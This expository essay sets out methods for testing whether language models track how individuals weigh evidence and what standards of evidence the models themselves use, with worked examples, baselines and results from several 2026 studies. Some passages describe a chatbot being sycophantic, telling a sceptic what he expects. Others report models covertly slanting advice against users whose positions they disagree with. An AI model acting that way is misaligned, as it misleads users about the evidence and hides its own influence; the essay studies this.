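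The most informative volunteers are pairs who start with the same credence for different reasons. Suppose Ingrid and Marcus are both 70 per cent sure that magnesium improves sleep, Ingrid because of a small trial and Marcus because his sister swears by it. They then read about a large trial that found no effect. Ingrid's credence falls to 30 per cent and Marcus's to 65. The table compares these credences with several possible predictions. All the numbers are invented.

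| | Ingrid | Marcus | Average error | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they report | 30 | 65 | – | 35 |
| Prediction that nobody changes their mind | 70 | 70 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Average rating of all volunteers | 50 | 50 | 17.5 | 0 |
| The model's own reaction to the trial | 25 | 25 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Model A's prediction | 40 | 40 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Model B's prediction | 35 | 60 | 5 | 25 |

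Model A is wrong by 10 points about Ingrid and 25 about Marcus, an average of 17.5, and it misses the 35-point difference between them completely. A model that can't tell Ingrid and Marcus apart can't do better than that, because any single number from 30 to 65, used for both people, gives the same average error. Model B is wrong by 5 points about each of them and predicts most of the difference.

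We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly Ingrid and Marcus each counted the trial as evidence against magnesium. Both started with odds of 2.33 to 1 in favour of magnesium. Ingrid ended at 0.43 to 1, so she treated the result as about 5.4 times more likely if magnesium doesn't work than if it does. Marcus ended at 1.86 to 1, so he treated it as only about 1.3 times more likely. A model that represented both of them accurately would have to infer roughly these ratios from their conversations.

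One trial can't show why Marcus hardly moved. He may give trials little weight, or he may be hard to persuade of anything. He may also have more evidence behind his 70 per cent than Ingrid does. Li and colleagues used coin tosses to measure this difference in models. Volunteers should therefore also read other kinds of evidence, such as several people's accounts of taking magnesium without sleeping any better. If those accounts move Marcus a lot and Ingrid very little, the two differ in what they count as evidence. If Marcus ignores the accounts too, he is probably just hard to persuade about magnesium.

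Some volunteers should read an irrelevant text, because people's ratings change a little even when they have learned nothing. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 10 points per person. The difference between two people's changes then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a single pair is weak evidence. Averaging over 200 pairs reduces the uncertainty in the mean difference to about 1 point.

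An evaluation also needs to control for how claims are worded. Pohl and colleagues gave half their participants a reversed version of each statement. On universal basic income, people's support fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale whichever version they saw. Gemini 3 Flash predicted a fall of 0.54 points with one version and 0.05 with the other, so its predictions depended on wording that made little difference to people.

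Simulated users would be cheaper than real ones, but they would defeat the purpose of the evaluation. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how simulated users keep cooperating with a chatbot when real users would give up. The researchers edited a simulator's activations to make it behave more like a user. Its messages became more realistic, but it also exaggerated the behaviour it had been told to show, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. A simulated Marcus might well be a caricature of someone who distrusts trials, which a model could predict more easily than a real person.

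### Studies that supply part of the design

Pohl and colleagues' study is the closest to this design because it compared each prediction with the actual response of the person the model was simulating. But the models got demographic and personality data instead of conversations, and leaving those data out made no consistent difference to the predictions. Almost none of those data predicted how people's views actually changed, so traits like age and agreeableness may have little bearing on how someone weighs an argument.

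*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded 171 people's beliefs before and after they talked to a language model, and 106 of them had chosen the claim themselves. Letting people choose the claim is worth copying, because people have reasons for beliefs they care about. But it makes pairs harder to find, because fewer people will have rated the same claim.

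Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar's study of physics students, published in July 2026, comes closest to linking students' measured epistemology with their use of a chatbot. Students filled in the questionnaire a week before an online lesson about waves, which combined simulations with a chatbot. Of the 1,048 students who did both, 52 per cent wanted the chatbot to guide them first and give answers if they got stuck, 40 per cent wanted direct answers and 8 per cent wanted guidance only. These groups' average questionnaire scores were 69.7, 67.9 and 68.8 per cent respectively. The differences between the groups explain less than 1 per cent of the variation in students' scores.

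The groups differed most on whether scientific knowledge changes, which is also where students' answers were least consistent. The analysis used only a preference that students stated before the lesson, so it doesn't show that chatbots can't infer a student's epistemology. A follow-up could have a model read each student's messages and predict how the student will react when a simulation contradicts their expectations. For example, a student who expects waves to travel faster along a heavier string, and then sees them travel more slowly, might change their mind or suspect the simulation.

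Both studies should use people's reactions to evidence as the answer key, rather than the questionnaire, because people's questionnaire answers can be so inconsistent. Researchers could still use the questionnaire for comparison by predicting the same reactions from its scores with a simple regression. A model that predicts better than the regression is using information from the conversations that the questionnaire didn't capture.

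### What the predictions have to beat

A low average error can be misleading, as Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's scores for openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 points. Random draws from the general population's scores were off by 0.68, so GPT-4 appeared to have learned something from the posts.

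Di Cursi and colleagues then had the models fill in the questionnaire without any posts. GPT-4's error rose only to 0.58, and two small models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of 0.47. The people in the sample happened to score very high on openness, and so did the models' default answers. With the posts, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter. These are old models, but a new one could also get a good average because its default answers happen to match the sample.

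*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* has a similar result for survey answers. Twins built from a person's full profile had an accuracy of 0.748, and twins built from demographics alone had 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629, so even the full profile beat chance by only about 0.12.

The experiment with Ingrid and Marcus therefore needs several baselines:

- The prediction that nobody changes their mind. This is harder to beat than it sounds, because Pohl and colleagues' participants often kept their view after reading the comments.
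- The average reaction of the other volunteers, and the average for people of the same age, sex and education.
- The model's own reaction, which the experimenter gets with a direct prompt. If the predictions for Ingrid and Marcus both stay close to it, the model is assuming that other people think as it does.
- The model's prediction for Marcus when it reads Ingrid's conversations by mistake. If this is as accurate as the prediction from his own conversations, the model is not using what he wrote.

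There is some reason to expect models to fall back on their own reactions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of arguments with whether the arguments had actually persuaded people, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and whether an argument stayed on topic, and less to novelty and emotional appeal.

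The score should also reward a model for knowing how sure to be. The Brier score does this for yes-or-no outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, which counts as 1 or 0:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Suppose a model has to forecast whether each person's credence will fall by more than 20 points, and only Ingrid's does. A model that assigns probabilities of 80 per cent to Ingrid and 10 per cent to Marcus has a Brier score of (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.025. A baseline that assigns 50 per cent to both scores 0.25, so the model's skill is 1 − 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.9. A model that assigns 60 per cent to both scores 0.26, so its skill is slightly below zero. *Change My View?* (2026) uses Brier scores and skill to evaluate forecasts of whether someone who has posted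 an opinion online will change it after reading a reply.

Evaluations should report skill alongside a separate score for how well the model predicts differences within pairs. A model could do well overall by predicting which trials people generally find convincing, even if it predicted no difference between Ingrid and Marcus. That result would be evidence of knowledge about people in general, but evidence against the claim that the model represents an individual's standards.

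### Whether the answer uses the prediction

After the predictions, Ingrid and Marcus should both ask the chatbot whether to keep taking magnesium. The two replies should give the same estimate of how likely it is to work, because the evidence is the same, but the explanations should differ. Ingrid may want to know why a small trial found an effect that a large one didn't, while Marcus needs to hear what else might explain his sister's better sleep. If the chatbot predicts that Marcus will not accept the trial and so tells him that magnesium probably works, it is using the prediction to be sycophantic.

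To test whether the model uses its prediction about Marcus, the experimenter can change that prediction and see whether the reply changes. For example, they could insert a false note that Marcus lowers his credence sharply whenever a large trial fails. If the explanation he gets stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on any such prediction. Checking whether the reply persuades Marcus isn't enough. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a model can persuade people with memorised rhetoric and generic strategies, which need no picture of the person.

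The prediction and the reply should also come from the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probabilities generally predicted its decisions better when both followed the same reasoning than when they came from separate attempts at the same case. The experimenter can have the model reason once about Marcus, then copy the conversation and ask for the prediction in one copy and the reply in the other. If the model reasons separately for each, a mismatch might only mean that it reached different conclusions on the two occasions.

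### Thirty-two versions of one claim

To study a model's own epistemology, the experimenter leaves Marcus out and varies the source. This is difficult because the features that make a source credible usually occur together. Professors tend to have good track records, give reasons and have colleagues who agree with them, so a model that believes professors might be responding to any of these.

The solution is a factorial design, in which every combination of features occurs equally often. Suppose someone claims that an invented bridge closed because of a cracked bearing. The experimenter varies five things:

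- Title: the person is a chartered engineer, or has no title.
- Track record: the person was right about 7 of the last 8 closures, or about 4 of 8.
- Stated reasons: the person gives measurements from an inspection, or no reason.
- Supporters: three other people say the same after their own inspections, or nobody does.
- Plausibility: cracked bearings are a common cause of closures, or a rare one.

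This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions. The model gives its credence in each one, and the experimenter repeats the exercise with many other claims. Because half of the engineers have poor records and half of the people without titles have good ones, the effect of a title can no longer be confused with the effect of a record. A regression then finds the weights that best fit the answers:

log odds of belief = b₀ + b₁ × title + b₂ × record + b₃ × reasons + b₄ × supporters + b₅ × plausibility

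Each feature counts as 1 if it is present (or good) and 0 otherwise. The b's are the weights, and the logarithm is natural. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, because e^0.7 is about 2. If the title has that weight, it moves a credence of 50 per cent to 67, but one of 90 per cent only to 95 and one of 5 per cent to about 10. Credences near the ends of the scale have less room to move, and log odds account for this.

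Log odds also make the weights easy to compare with Bayes' rule, under which each independent piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. On a yes-or-no question, being right 7 times out of 8 instead of half the time should therefore have a weight of ln 7, or about 1.9. With the small-sample correction used for the forecasters in Harrow, the weight should be about 1.4.

The title has no such target, because its proper weight depends on what other information the model is given. A title is useful information about a stranger, but it should matter much less once the model is given a record showing that the engineer is right only half the time. The design should therefore include some versions with no record, and the regression should include interactions, which allow the weight of one feature to depend on another.

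### What rival epistemologies predict

Different standards of belief predict different sets of weights. The table describes six simple ones.

| What the model mainly does | Title | Track record | Stated reasons | Supporters | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to credentials | Large, even if the record is poor | Small | Small | Large only if they have titles | Small |
| Trusts track records | Near zero once the record is known | Large (about 1.4 to 1.9) | Small | Depends on their records | Moderate |
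| Judges the evidence | Near zero | Small if the reasons are good | Large if sound, zero or negative if not | Large only if they checked separately | Moderate |
| Counts heads | Small | Small | Small | Large, even if they repeat one report | Small |
| Keeps to what it already thinks | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Very large |
| Responds to style | Changes with the wording | Small | Large, sound or not | Large if the text is repeated | Small |

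Bayes' rule has no row because it is compatible with several of them, depending on what the model thinks each feature is evidence of. Most models will probably fall between rows. The useful comparisons are those for which two rows predict different results, and existing studies have already made some of these comparisons.

The disagreement about titles is unresolved. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four models on yes-or-no questions after telling them that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. Calling the group "experts" rather than "LLMs" multiplied the odds that a model would go along with it by about 2.7 (a log-odds weight of 1.00). Friends had no more influence than language models.

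In Llama 3.3 70B, nine experts who were wrong shifted the log odds towards their answer by 7.97, and nine friends shifted them by 2.31. A Bayesian would move that far if the nine people had reached their answers independently and each expert was right about 71 per cent of the time and each friend about 56 per cent. Those assumptions are defensible, but nobody in the experiment had a track record, so the model may have used the label as a substitute for one. If the weight of "expert" stayed near 1.00 after the prompt included a long and mediocre track record for the experts, that would count against that charitable reading.

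The closest existing design for track records comes from *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026). The researchers wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagree, and varied the sources' records, the quality of the evidence and whether reports came from separate observations. In one test, a source that had been right 7 times out of 8 contradicted one that had been right 4 times out of 8, and the researchers then swapped the two records. A model that always sides with the better record should change its answer every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. In a separate conversation, they also asked which source had the better record. The table shows results for six of the 13 models, ignoring the direction of the effects in the last column.

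| | Correctly named the better record (%) | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate observations | Effect of the order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

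Nearly all of these models could tell which record was better, but they differed widely in whether this affected their answers. This is stronger evidence of different standards than a difference in knowledge would be. It also agrees with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that models only partly use their own ratings of news sites.

Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of adding people from the effect of adding observations. Qwen3.5-27B's choices changed by 2.0 points when they repeated one report, by 5.7 points when another person passed on the same observation, and by 58.7 points when that person had made a separate observation. This model evidently does not just count people, at least when the prompt specifies where each report came from. The result looks better than the one from Schuster and colleagues, whose models were swayed by a repeated table, but their tables didn't show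 how anyone had obtained the answer.

A single list of weights can still mislead. Separate observations changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 0.7 points in the main design, but by 42.3 points in the test that compared two people sharing an observation with two people who had each made their own. Perhaps the record already determined the choices in the main design, so the observations had little effect. This is another reason the regression needs interactions.

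When an evaluation tests how models respond to stated reasons, the critical comparison is between good reasons and reasons that only look good. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers who stay with a company. One source backed up its estimate with a survey of 2,400 people and a margin of error that made the full range only 0.06 percentage points wide. That is impossible for a survey of this size, which should give a range about 3.5 points wide when the estimate is 75 per cent.

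The models identified the mistake at least 95 per cent of the time when they reviewed that claim on its own, but mostly ignored it in the discussion. Across three professional fields, impossible statistics added about 74 per cent as much influence as valid ones when no other source agreed with the claim. In one of the fields, models rarely spotted the mistake even on its own, so ignorance explains part of this. When told to check the numbers, some models trusted the impossible statistics less, but they also trusted the valid ones less. These results fit the last row of the table better than the third. The bridge experiment should therefore include three versions of the stated reasons: none, sound measurements and impossible measurements.

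### Controls for the weights

The prompt can create or hide a weight. When Zhang and colleagues added a passage of irrelevant text to their scenarios, the effect of text order in Qwen3.5-27B fell from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Restating the relevant facts instead raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points, and organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4.

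The facts were in the prompt all along, so the first rise suggests that this model gives records little weight partly because it doesn't consider them, much as models fail at belief confirmation by answering a different question. A weight near zero that rises after a neutral reminder counts against the idea that the model thinks records are irrelevant. The experimenter supplied the rule, so the further rise after it shows how well the model follows an instruction and should not count as part of the model's own epistemology. Every scenario also needs several wordings, with the order of the reports and of the answer options shuffled. If the weights vary as much between wordings as between models, there is no stable standard to describe.

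Floor effects are a particular problem for log odds, which are infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, so the regression can't use those answers. The simplest precaution is to pick claims to which the model gives a credence between 20 and 80 per cent when nobody has endorsed them. If a low weight persists with these claims, a floor effect can't be the explanation. Jhang tested another precaution, asking for five possible estimates with a weight for each and then taking the average. This reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points, but in some set-ups it also made the models respond less to new information, by up to 13.7 points.

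Role-play needs its own control because, as in Guan's village, a prompt can change both the facts of an imaginary world and the character the model plays. The experimenter should separate these with three prompts. The first says that spirits exist in the village and asks for the model's own judgement, the second has the model play a villager without saying whether spirits exist, and the third says that spirits exist and has the model play a villager. If the weights change only when the model plays a villager, they describe the character and not how the model reasons from those facts.

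Comparing base and tuned models could show where a standard comes from. Guan suggests this comparison for models' different treatment of science and religion, which might come from their pretraining text or from later training to be respectful about faith. Both versions should complete the same passages, so that the base model's trouble with questions doesn't distort the comparison. If the base model already weighs evidence the same way, instruction tuning didn't create that standard. Pradhan and Goley found that the later training they examined made models rely more on whether an argument looks statistical, without teaching them to check the numbers. Pohl and colleagues compared successive training stages of the OLMo 3 models and found no general trend in the accuracy of their predictions about people.

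Comparisons between models also need to account for how each model uses the rating scale. One model may use the whole scale from 0 to 100 while another stays between 30 and 70, which makes all of the second model's weights smaller. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images judge news pages, handles this by dividing the effect of the source's name by the effect of the content. This ratio doesn't depend on how much of the scale a model uses. In the bridge experiment, dividing the weight of the title by the weight of the record would serve the same purpose.

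The last control is a test on new claims. Weights estimated from claims about bridges should predict the model's answers about medicines or local history, and predict them better than other models' weights do. If the model's weights fail either test, they don't describe a general standard of its own.

### Ratings and advice

People rarely ask a chatbot for a rating from 0 to 100, and a model's ratings may be a poor guide to what it says when they ask what to do. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) compared the positions six models stated with the advice they gave on 220 questions with no agreed answer, from student debt to the best way of building a web service. They first forced each model to pick a side. In new conversations, a user then leaned towards one side or the other and asked for help with the decision.

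Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, according to how strongly it backed one side. The researchers turned each pair of scores into two numbers. If x is the score when the user leans towards the model's own choice and y is the score when the user leans the other way, with positive scores favouring the model's choice, then:

influence of the model's own view = (x + y) / 2

influence of the user's view = (x − y) / 2

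Suppose a model prefers to cancel student debt. Its reply scores +3 when the user wants to cancel the debt and +1 when the user doesn't. The model's own view then has an influence of 2 and the user's view an influence of 1. A model that always agreed with the user would score +4 and −4, so its own view would have an influence of 0 and the user's view an influence of 4.

When asked for advice on public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both declined to reach a verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent. A test that used only advice would have missed this difference, while forced choices alone would have given a poor idea of what Muse tells people.

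A model's view can also affect its advice without appearing in it. Across all six models, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 per cent of the time when the model had picked the other side, and 16 per cent when it had picked the same one. Most of the replies that argued against the user did not present the opposing view as the model's own. A reader who saw only one reply could not tell that the model would have been gentler about the opposite opinion.

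Pradhan and colleagues measured opinions, but their method would also work for standards of evidence. In the bridge experiment, a user could describe the same 32 versions and ask whether to plan a long detour. Judges who don't know which version the model saw would estimate how likely the cracked bearing seems from the reply, and the same regression would produce a second set of weights. If the track record has a large weight in the ratings but none in the advice, the ratings show how the model fills in a scale, not the standard that its users encounter.
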